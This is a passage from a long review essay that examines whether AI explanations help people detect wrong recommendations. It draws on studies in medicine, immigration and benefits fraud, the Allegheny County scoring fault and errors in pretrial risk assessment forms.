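They found no significant difference between results with and without explanations, and suggest that researchers give the subject less attention. Their test is less direct than Haag's because it compares results across experiments that also differ in their tasks and models, but the two findings agree.

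It can make sense to keep a person involved even when the person and the AI together perform worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where full automation is impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, the right standard is whether the combination outperforms the person alone. Their estimate of that improvement may be too high, because they found signs that journals favour studies that report one.

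Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and drew a more hopeful conclusion. The typical study gave people one session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. The immigration experiment closely fits this description. When people got explanations but no feedback, person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both, they did better, by 0.30, although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

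Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn when the AI is reliable. This is plausible, but none of the studies tested it by giving feedback to only some participants. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants had feedback, and those who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But so did those who saw only the AI's confidence, so studies with feedback could produce this result even if explanations did no good. Feedback may be hard to provide in an immigration service, where officials may not learn for years, if ever, that a refusal was wrong.

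### Tasks with a known answer

These averages come mainly from tasks in which researchers could mark each decision right or wrong. Disputed cases were left out at several stages. Bansal and colleagues removed ambiguous reviews because they could not have scored people's answers. Haag later excluded 37 reports that had no objective measure of yes-or-no decisions. The immigration experiment also used only uncontested cases.

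We therefore can't learn much about wicked problems from the averages. To include the case of the family that did not report a grandmother's gifts, researchers would have to settle the question that divides the officials themselves. A meta-analysis of accuracy can't show whether explanations work less well in disputed cases or help people see exactly what they disagree about.

Many participants were online workers or students, which further limits the findings. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, which describes a review of 229 experimental reports, notes that researchers often test general users on decisions that really require expertise. Its preliminary conclusion is that nobody can yet say whether XAI works in general. Experts may be better at recognising a bad reason, but some evidence suggests that explanations don't help them either. *Beyond AI advice*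 (2026) reanalysed an experiment with expert dermatologists, who did no better with explained advice than with advice alone.

Explanations might also improve things other than accuracy. Haag notes that accuracy leaves out decision time, mental effort, long-term learning and whether people trust the system to the right degree. It also leaves out whether the person affected can contest the decision. In these experiments, a case ends when the participant answers. A real applicant who reads "income below the minimum" may notice that the figure is from an old job, send in a new payslip and get the refusal reversed. The explanation would have helped the applicant, but the official's original decision would still count as a mistake.

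## What explanations do when the recommendation is wrong

The small average benefit that Haag found could mean that explanations hardly change people's decisions, or that they help when the advice is correct and hurt almost as much when it is wrong. An immigration service that relies on officials to catch the software's mistakes needs to know which is true.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the two effects separately. In the study, 257 medical students in Wuhan each answered 15 exam questions, for 3,855 decisions in total. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, one of them right. Students first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and about half also saw the model's written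 reasons. All the students then divided the points again. Accuracy here means the final probability that a student put on the right drug, and the payment rule rewarded honest estimates.

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Effect of the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

GPT-4o was right 73 percent of the time, so the reasons helped on average:

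0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

If the two effects stayed fixed, the reasons would stop helping once the AI's accuracy fell to about 44 percent, the value of *p* at which *p* × 6.3 = (1 − *p*) × 4.9. This estimate is rough, since the most and least favourable ends of both confidence intervals give break-even points of 19 and 62 percent. The effects would probably also change, because people who often see an AI fail may read its reasons more critically.

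The sum also treats a point gained and a point lost as equally important. Correct advice adds 4.6 points and wrong advice subtracts 1.3, so the benefit disappears if a lost point matters more than about 3.5 times as much as a gained one. The ratio could easily be higher than that for an agency if the AI's errors were mostly wrongful asylum refusals and its correct advice mostly prevented small overpayments.

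The results look worse for human review when they are split by the student's first answer:

| First answer | AI | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Nearly all of the benefit went to students who had started with the wrong drug. The third row covers students who had started with the right drug when the software recommended a wrong one. Agencies keep human reviewers for this situation. Without explanations, these students stayed with their correct first choice only 35.7 percent of the time, and explanations lowered that figure by 14.4 percentage points.

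### Equally persuasive reasons

Khanna and colleagues think the harm arises because a language model can write equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, but readers take a convincing reason as a sign that the answer is right. They express this as a change to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a student thinks a drug has a 30 percent chance of being right, and an AI with 73 percent accuracy then recommends it. If the AI errs equally often towards each of the other four drugs, the student's probability should rise to

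(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27/4) = 0.82.

In the model, a written reason multiplies 0.30 × 0.73 by exp(λ*q*), where *q* is how good the reason seems and λ is how easily the reader is swayed. If this factor is 2, the student's probability that the recommended drug is right becomes 0.90 instead of 0.82. This is an improvement if the drug is right, but if it is wrong, the probability left for all the other drugs, including the right one, falls from 0.18 to 0.10. Because *q* is on average the same whether the drug is right or wrong, how good the reason seems can't help the student tell whether to trust the recommendation.

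The researchers also used the size of each student's change of mind to work out how accurate a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have to believe the AI was to change their mind that much.

| Implied accuracy of the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With reasons | 88.2% | 79.2% |

All four figures are above the true 73 percent. This may reflect good judgement when the advice was correct, since a student who recognises good advice should give it extra weight, but it is overreliance when the advice was wrong. The reasons raised the implied accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and 3.4 when it was wrong, which fits with their being about equally persuasive in both cases. That remains an assumption, because nobody asked the students how convincing they found each reason.

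A study of chest X-rays suggests that the effect of explaining wrong advice depends on the reader. In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge findings suggested by an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. They generally rated explanations of wrong advice much lower, so the written explanations did contain clues to the AI's mistakes, at least for a specialist. The participants, who were not specialists, made less use of these clues in written explanations than in heat maps, a form of saliency map.

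When the AI was wrong, participants with written reasons were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heat maps. Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation over all cases, so the harm again did not show in the average. Participants still liked the written reasons best, and they thought the model with heat maps was less accurate, although the same classifier produced all the advice.

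Explanations may lead people to follow wrong recommendations even when the wording is neutral. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* compared neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive reasons among 320 online participants. Participants followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral reasons than when it gave only a prediction. Extremely persuasive reasons did not increase reliance further, perhaps because they sounded exaggerated. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

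### Adding a probability

An obvious safeguard is to report the AI's uncertainty. Khanna and colleagues showed half of their students a single recommended drug and the other half the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70 and 30 percent. The table shows the average probability that students assigned to the right drug.

| | AI right, no reasons | AI right, reasons | AI wrong, no reasons | AI wrong, reasons |
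|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points if they also saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they did not. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities increases the harm. They suggest that a convincing explanation for recommending one drug makes students falsely certain of it, despite the uncertainty shown in the probabilities.

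The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two losses is 3.5 points with a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw both probabilities and reasons also did better when the advice was wrong than students who saw one drug and reasons. It seems more accurate to say that the probabilities helped and the reasons undid much of that benefit.

The design may explain that pattern. The format with probabilities also named a second drug, which must sometimes have been the right one when the first was wrong. The written reasons then favored the first drug over the second. In the paper's example, the advice is to start with a statin and consider the other drug only later.

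### What the 13 percent and the 21 percent measure

A larger study, on skin diagnosis, appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI), Orson Xu says that a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong. These figures do not measure the effect of the explanations alone.

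*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), measures the effect of the prediction and the explanation together, compared with how participants did without AI. In the study, 623 lay people each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or written reasons.

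| Shown with the prediction | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 1.7 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 1.6 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | 1.6 |

Compared with the bare prediction, the written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, the reasons help on balance only if the AI is right more than about 58 percent of the time, a somewhat higher threshold than in the Wuhan experiment. The AI was right 83 percent of the time, so the reasons added 2.9 points overall, although the overall differences between the four kinds of help were not significant.

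Gains and losses grew together, so the ratio in the last column hardly changed. If the explanations had helped people tell good advice from bad, the losses should have shrunk relative to the gains. The explanations changed how much people followed the AI but apparently did not help them judge when to follow it.

A separate language model wrote the reasons after a classifier had made the prediction, so they could not describe the classifier's own calculation. Xu and colleagues found that the language model seldom invented symptoms and more often interpreted ambiguous ones to fit the prediction. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but a lay reader had no way of knowing how much is normal. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based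 on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

### Did the doctors resist?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who seemed much harder to mislead. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. The doctors gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written reasons. The news reports emphasize both results, but both are less certain than they sound.

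The doctors had a far harder task than the lay people. They had to name the disease in each photograph, with help from a list of 445, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time. They therefore had little accuracy to lose by following bad advice. The bare prediction appeared to have an 8.1-point advantage over written reasons, but the interval runs from a 20.7-point advantage to a 4.4-point disadvantage.

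To separate experience from difficulty, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning that all their correct answers were on images the AI also got right. But a student who ignored the AI and knew little about skin diseases could also fit this definition. The comparison therefore does not separate deference from lack of knowledge, and neither does the finding that deferential people did worse without AI.

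The written reasons did have one benefit, because the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with the reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than with no AI (0.08). A doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients to a specialist, and an official could pass doubtful files to a colleague. However, the doctors' resistance to wrong recommendations seemed to weaken when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

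### Trust and responsibility

Explanations might also cause harm by changing how people see their own role. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw SHAP attributions. The researchers had tampered with some input data so that half the recommendations were wrong.

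On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. Advice that was right half the time therefore made their answers slightly less accurate, whereas it had helped in the Dutch immigration experiment.

Participants then answered a questionnaire about how clear the AI's reasoning had been, how competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues estimated how these answers were related to wrong switches. A positive estimate means that higher ratings went with more wrong switches.

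| Link between perceived transparency and wrong switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility shifted to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the outcome, those who found its reasoning clearer switched to its wrong recommendations less often, as designers of explanations hope. But people who found the reasoning clearer also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and both attitudes went with more switches to wrong recommendations. Together, these two effects outweighed the direct benefit of clearer reasoning.

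This account of how a clear explanation could make people less careful is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. The researchers randomised only whether people saw an explanation, and seeing one raised perceived transparency by a modest 0.192. Multiplying that by the total effect of 0.173 gives an effect of about 0.03 on wrong switches, which is close to zero. The other links are correlations. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so those who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify their choice.

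Officials may also feel differently about responsibility than people guessing car prices online. An official who signs a refusal and may have to defend it in court has a reason to check it. But if managers question every departure from the recommendation, following the AI becomes safer for the official, and a tidy explanation gives them an excuse to do so.

### Does expertise protect people?

In the Wuhan experiment, when the AI was wrong, seeing its reasons lowered accuracy more among the best quarter of students than among the weakest, though the best students also had more to lose. Their accuracy fell from 25.5 to 15.5 percent, while that of the weakest fell from 9.2 to 6.6 percent. Knowledge still helped, since the best students did better on wrong advice with the reasons than any other quarter did without them.

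Khanna and colleagues report that explanations left the best quarter 2.0 points worse off overall, but the effects they list imply a gain of 0.4 points. Those effects are a gain of 4.2 points when the AI's advice was correct, which was 73 percent of the time, and a loss of 10.0 points when it was wrong. The paper often calls its participants physicians, but all of them were students answering exam questions.

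*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made them less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. If correct explanations really had no benefit, explanations from any AI that sometimes erred would do novices more harm than good. But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, and the Wuhan students, who were further along in their training, clearly benefited from correct explanations.

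Biased models also misled experienced clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians with deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73 percent. When the predictions came with heat maps that could have revealed the bias, accuracy fell by 9.1 points. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the heat maps helped.

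Two other studies found that explanations helped professionals. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a language model to explain a diagnosis. Physicians who read its step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 percent better than those who saw only its answer, and Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped the physicians find and correct the model's errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists were 79.9 percent accurate with AI alone and 82.7 percent accurate when it came with explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse.

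Some of this conflict probably comes from what the studies measured. The dermatologists' gain of 2.8 points is an average over right and wrong advice, and it is about the same size as the overall gains among the Wuhan students and the lay people judging moles. Explanations made both of those groups worse at handling the AI's errors. A higher average is good for patients overall, but it is weak evidence that anyone has become better at catching mistakes.

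The number of possible answers also matters. Rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no question gives the right answer, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one among hundreds. A count of correct diagnoses may therefore miss both good scepticism and bad deference. Permit decisions are closer to the lay people's task, so the primary care doctors' apparent resistance is a poor guide to how officials would behave.

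The kind of explanation may account for more of the difference. Written reasons did more harm than heat maps, both among the lay people and in the chest X-ray study. Jabbour and colleagues, who found no added harm, used heat maps. With a heat map, readers have to work out what the highlighted area means, whereas written reasons include the interpretation. This pattern does not fit every result, since the step-by-step reasoning that helped physicians was also text.

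The most important factor may be whether readers can check the reason against something else. Dermatologists can look at the mole for the irregular border that the explanation mentions, and they know how irregular a harmless mole can be. Lay people can look at the border too, but they lack that knowledge. Likewise, an official has to know the exemptions to check a claim that none applies.

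## Wrong input data and missing context

A model can work exactly as its designers intended and still give a wrong result because someone typed a wrong number. Suppose a city uses this invented formula to score households on benefits for their risk of fraud:

score = 50 − 0.02 × (monthly income − 2,000) + 5 × (address changes − 1)

The average household has an income of €2,000 and has moved once, so the average score is 50. The city investigates every household that scores above 70. Anyone can read this model, and its scores are easy to attribute because each input adds its own term. SHAP gives the same numbers if it uses marginal averaging. The table shows two households, each once with correct data and once with an error.

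| Household | Income on file | Moves on file | Income contributes | Moves contribute | Score | Investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2,100 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 48 | No |
| A, with error | 210 | 1 | +35.8 | 0 | 85.8 | Yes |
| B, correct | 2,100 | 6 | −2 | +25 | 73 | Yes |
| B, with error | 2,100 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 48 | No |

A clerk left out a digit of household A's income. The explanation correctly shows that income added 35.8 points in the calculation. With the right figure, income would have subtracted 2 points, so the typing error accounts for 37.8 points, but the attribution doesn't separate the error's effect from the rest. The official learns which number matters most but needs a payslip to find out that it is wrong.

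The error for household B is harder to find. The family moved six times, but the file records one move. One move is average, so its contribution is zero, and an official reading the explanation has no reason to check the address history. The last row of the table has the same numbers as the first, although only one of the records is correct. Any explanation computed from the recorded data must therefore be the same for both, so even one that is perfectly faithful to the model cannot reveal the input error. Software that fills gaps in a file with average values can hide facts in the same way.

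An official might wonder how anyone lives on €210 a month, but less extreme errors look normal. If the clerk swaps two digits and enters an income of €1,200 for a household that has moved twice, the score is 71 instead of 53, though neither the income nor the number of moves is unusual.

Claimants are often better placed than officials to notice such errors. Household A would see at once that the city has the wrong figure if it received the counterfactual "with an income of €1,000 or more, you would not be under investigation". But this works only for people who receive an explanation. The city is not investigating household B, so it has nothing to explain to them, and they have no reason to complain.

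### Unusual cases and visible formulas

An official who has no payslip to check may still notice something odd in the file. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a readable model can make this harder.

The data in these experiments were correct, but some apartments had a strange layout, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prices for these apartments were far too high. Only some participants saw the model's formula.

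In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it has no true price, but they also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula made larger errors on the real apartment than people who saw only the prediction. People who had no model came closer to its real price than those who had one.

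The third experiment found no such harm. Its 1,000 participants had estimated every apartment's price before they heard about the model, and doing so may have made them look more closely at each one.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a simple remedy by showing half of them a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who got no warning, those who saw the formula again corrected the model less than those who did not. People who saw the warning in general moved further from the inflated price, and the formula no longer made a significant difference.

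Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much information, so they overlooked the strange layout. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, but the formula in the fourth experiment had only two inputs. Perhaps seeing the calculation also makes a price seem well founded, so people follow the arithmetic instead of thinking about the apartment, and the warning would help with that too.

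The researchers suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and alert users to them. In the fraud example, this model would probably catch the income of €210. It would miss household B's error, because a single address change is not unusual. The city would have to compare the file with another source, such as its register of residents, to catch that error.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

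A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed how workers respond to wrong scores when they do have other information. Workers on a child-protection hotline there decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the chances that a child will enter foster care or be the subject of another call. If the foster care score is 18 or more, workers need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation.

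After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zero for some inputs. A family with a long history could therefore look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the scores workers saw had been right or close to right, but some had been far off.

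| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls flagged for mandatory investigation | 66% |
| Calls with that flag only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 shown, but the right score was higher | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a score of 11 to 15 shown | about 30% |

Among calls with the same displayed score, workers investigated those whose score was too low at about twice the rate of those whose score was correct. If they had followed the score blindly, the two rates would have been the same. When the correct score would have triggered a mandatory investigation, workers investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

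The workers also seem to have chosen well which families to investigate. Among the investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Besides using the tool, workers heard the call and could look up the family's correct history, which was still in the county's records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether workers who start after the launch will do as well.

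Workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only among the highest scores, and workers still investigated 57 percent of the calls wrongly given a mandatory flag. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, so 57 percent is not an error rate. Still, these results should be less reassuring to an agency that mainly worries about false accusations than to one that worries about overlooking children in danger.

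Some differences between the displayed and recalculated scores arose because records change as a case develops, for example when investigators identify a different person as the perpetrator. If investigations sometimes added information that raised the recalculated score, workers would look better at spotting underestimates than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

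The results also don't show that workers knew which scores were wrong, or noticed that the software had a fault. A worker who hears an alarming call and finds a long history will want to investigate regardless of the score, and so can make a good decision without noticing the fault.

The tool displayed neither an explanation nor its input values. If it had shown "previous calls: 0" next to records of four previous calls, someone might have found the fault sooner. But workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise both possibilities, but neither their data nor the Dutch immigration experiment, which included planted input errors, shows which is more likely.

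### Errors in criminal risk scores

Access to the original records is not always enough. San Francisco judges use the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score with nine factors, including age and criminal history, to help decide whom to release before trial. In July 2017 a judge followed its recommendation and released a 19-year-old who had been in custody for gun possession and parole violations. Five days later, someone shot and killed a photographer during a robbery. Prosecutors charged the released man and a companion, who both pleaded not guilty. According to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), staff at the non-profit that prepared the scores had miscounted the days he had previously spent in jail. ABC7 News reported that the form was wrongly marked "no" for whether he had served a prior sentence.

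The judge should also have had the man's criminal record, which listed his earlier sentence. In Allegheny County, workers used the records to form their own view of a family. In San Francisco, someone needed to compare one answer on the form with the record, but apparently nobody did. A prosecutor told reporters that judges find it hard to go against a score that looks scientific.

Judges may also have little time for such comparisons. A 2026 resolution of the City and County of San Francisco describes a contract under which the court receives the score with the incident report and the complete arrest record. But a federal court requires the authorities to submit eligible cases to a judge within eight hours of confirming a person's identity. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

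The rate of such errors is hard to estimate, even for a form with nine questions. The sheriff's staff recently reviewed 22 assessments and found them 98 percent accurate. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) objects that the review covered only 0.27 percent of the 8,134 assessments the provider completed in 2025. According to Mission Local (2026), the provider replied that it had exceeded the city's benchmark.

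The reviewers probably calculated the 98 percent figure from individual answers. It can't be the share of forms without errors, because a single faulty form among the 22 would lower that share to 95 percent. If they counted answers, with nine on each form, three or four of the 198 were wrong. If each error was on a different form, between 14 and 18 percent of the forms contained an error. The city's goal was only 85 percent. If that goal also refers to answers, and errors are spread at random, a provider could meet it with at least one error on 77 percent of its forms.

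Longer forms give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, the reoffending score, draws on 137 variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, warn that a 1 percent error rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's questionnaire. This is an exaggeration, because if errors are independent, about 75 percent of people would have at least one wrong entry and about 40 percent would have two or more. But the number of inputs does matter, since with nine inputs and the same error rate, fewer than 9 percent of people would have any wrong entries.

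Rudin and colleagues looked for errors by searching Florida records for people with long criminal histories and very low COMPAS scores. They argue that a score that looks too low is harder to explain than one that looks too high, which may reflect risk factors missing from the public data. According to the documentation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. They found several people with this combination and concluded that someone had entered data wrongly or left it out.

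They could not confirm this because the formula is secret. Errors in the public data may also be a cause. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that clerical errors matched close to 4 percent of people in this dataset with the wrong criminal records. Some of the surprising scores may therefore belong to people whose real records are short.

In a better-documented case, a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score and only then noticed a mistake on his form. He knew which entry was wrong but could not show that it had affected his score, so he could not get the decision changed. Rudin and colleagues conclude that people need to see how a model calculates the score as well as the data that go into it.

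This is a good argument for interpretable models, and it does not conflict with the example of household A. The household can't tell from the formula that the income is wrong. But once it has a payslip, it can put 2,100 into the formula, get a score of 48 and prove that the mistake caused the investigation. A faithful explanation can therefore help people contest an input error they have already found.

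A form can also be accurate but misleading. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) examines how charges that police record at an arrest but that never lead to a conviction affect the Public Safety Assessment. A reviewer who compares the form with the police record will find no mistake, but the charge may be a poor measure of what the person did.

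### What the model leaves out

COMPAS scores do not take the current charge into account. Rudin and colleagues mention a man charged with kidnapping who received the lowest possible score because he had no earlier offences. All his data may have been correct. A judge who knows about the omission can consider the charge separately, but may give it too little weight if they assume the score already includes it.

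The same problem arises with the fraud score. Suppose a third household has an income of €1,400 and has moved three times. Income adds 12 points and the moves add 10, so the household scores 72 and the city opens an investigation. The official then learns that the family's home burned down and that the city moved them twice. To use this information, the official has to know how the score treats moves, because the fire is a reason to lower the score only if it counts moves without considering why they happened. Without the 10 points for moving, the household would score 62, which is below the threshold.

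A list of contributions answers this question when the model has two inputs. With 60 inputs, the screen will probably show only the largest contributions. If moves are not on the list, the official can't tell whether the model ignores them or they made little difference in this case. The official therefore needs a complete list of the inputs, even if the screen hides most of their contributions. The model's developers can provide this list, although nobody could list all the facts that the model leaves out.

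Officials are often unsure what information a model has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews with child-protection call workers who had this problem and wanted the software to make clearer how its information complemented their own.

### Averaging when one should adjust

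*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studied what people do with facts that an algorithm lacks. It found that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's about the same weight every time, which the researchers call naïve advice weighting.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales well but has no data on promotions. A shop manager knows that one of two products is about to go on promotion, which will add 40 sales. The manager's forecasts are generally 10 sales too high.

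| | Algorithm | Manager | Average of the two | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product on promotion | 100 | 150 | 125 | 140 |
| Other product | 100 | 110 | 105 | 100 |

The average stays too close to the algorithm's forecast for the product on promotion, because the manager has important information that the algorithm lacks, and moves too far from it for the other product, because the manager has nothing to add. The manager would do better to start from the algorithm's forecast and add 40 for the promotion.

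In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and this habit increased their errors by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, and errors fell by 25 percent. This worked even when the algorithm was a black box, so people did not need to know how it combined its features. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to deviate from the algorithm only because of their private information, and errors fell by 34 percent.

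*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* applies the same idea by asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use, rather than asking them for their own forecast. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The fraud official could answer a similar question, such as "By how many points should the fire change the risk score?", without estimating the whole risk of fraud.

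Telling people which information a model lacks does not always help. Holstein and colleagues asked 664 people to predict house prices with a model that lacked three of the eight features participants could see: the quality of the materials, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. One group was not told about the missing features, another got a single message at the start, and a third got the message and also saw the missing features highlighted for every house.

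With the constant reminders, experienced people relied more on a combination of the model and the missing features, whereas some largely ignored the model without the reminders. But accuracy did not improve significantly. In all three groups, people's predictions were closer to the true price than the model's, by about $17,800 on average. The single message increased errors among less experienced people.

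Holstein and colleagues suggest that the reminders added little because people had only eight features to consider and learned from feedback on the first 12 houses. Some participants worked out how to correct the model without any reminder. An official with hundreds of data fields and no feedback would benefit more from being told what is missing, but this experiment can't show how much.

### Counting the same evidence twice

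The type of heating was, on its own, one of the best predictors of a house's price, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. Other features, such as the year of construction, may already have carried much of the same information. A person who knows that the model lacks the heating type, but not how much of its effect the prediction already includes, may adjust the predicted price too much.

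Experts make this mistake too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

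The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history brought their assessments 4.0 percent closer to the diagnostic standard, which the researchers obtained by combining the judgements of five specialists. The specialists had also seen the history, so radiologists who had it may have found it easier to agree with them. Giving radiologists both the AI's predictions and the history helped no more than one would expect from their separate effects.

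The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' assessments 18 percent closer to its own. This helped when the AI was confident but did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to the radiologists giving the AI too little weight and mistakenly treating its predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a disease is as likely to be present as absent. A radiologist then sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75 percent. If the AI also reports 75 percent based on the same shadow, the probability is still 75 percent. A radiologist who mistakes the AI's prediction for independent evidence multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9 to 1, or 90 percent. A fever in the clinical history, however, may be new evidence. If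 it is twice as common in patients with the disease and is unrelated to the shadow, it doubles the 3 to 1 odds to 6 to 1, or 86 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues show that AI help can be harmful when people treat overlapping evidence as independent, but not merely because they give the AI too little weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes the first mistake, called correlation neglect, in a general model of when AI help improves or impairs decisions.

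The radiologists had been told that the AI used only the X-ray, and had to pass a comprehension test before starting. Knowing what the model left out was therefore not enough, because they also had to judge how far its evidence overlapped with theirs. The experiment did not test explanations. A heat map might show radiologists that the AI had relied on the same shadow they had, but they might also take it as confirmation of their own reading.

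Because these mistakes are hard to correct, Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing the cases. Software would use the AI's prediction to assign most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. This may work when the data are reliable. But in the fraud example, household B's recorded score is 48, far below the threshold of 70. A similar rule would probably leave the case to the software, and nobody would find the five missing moves.

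## When explanations help people decide

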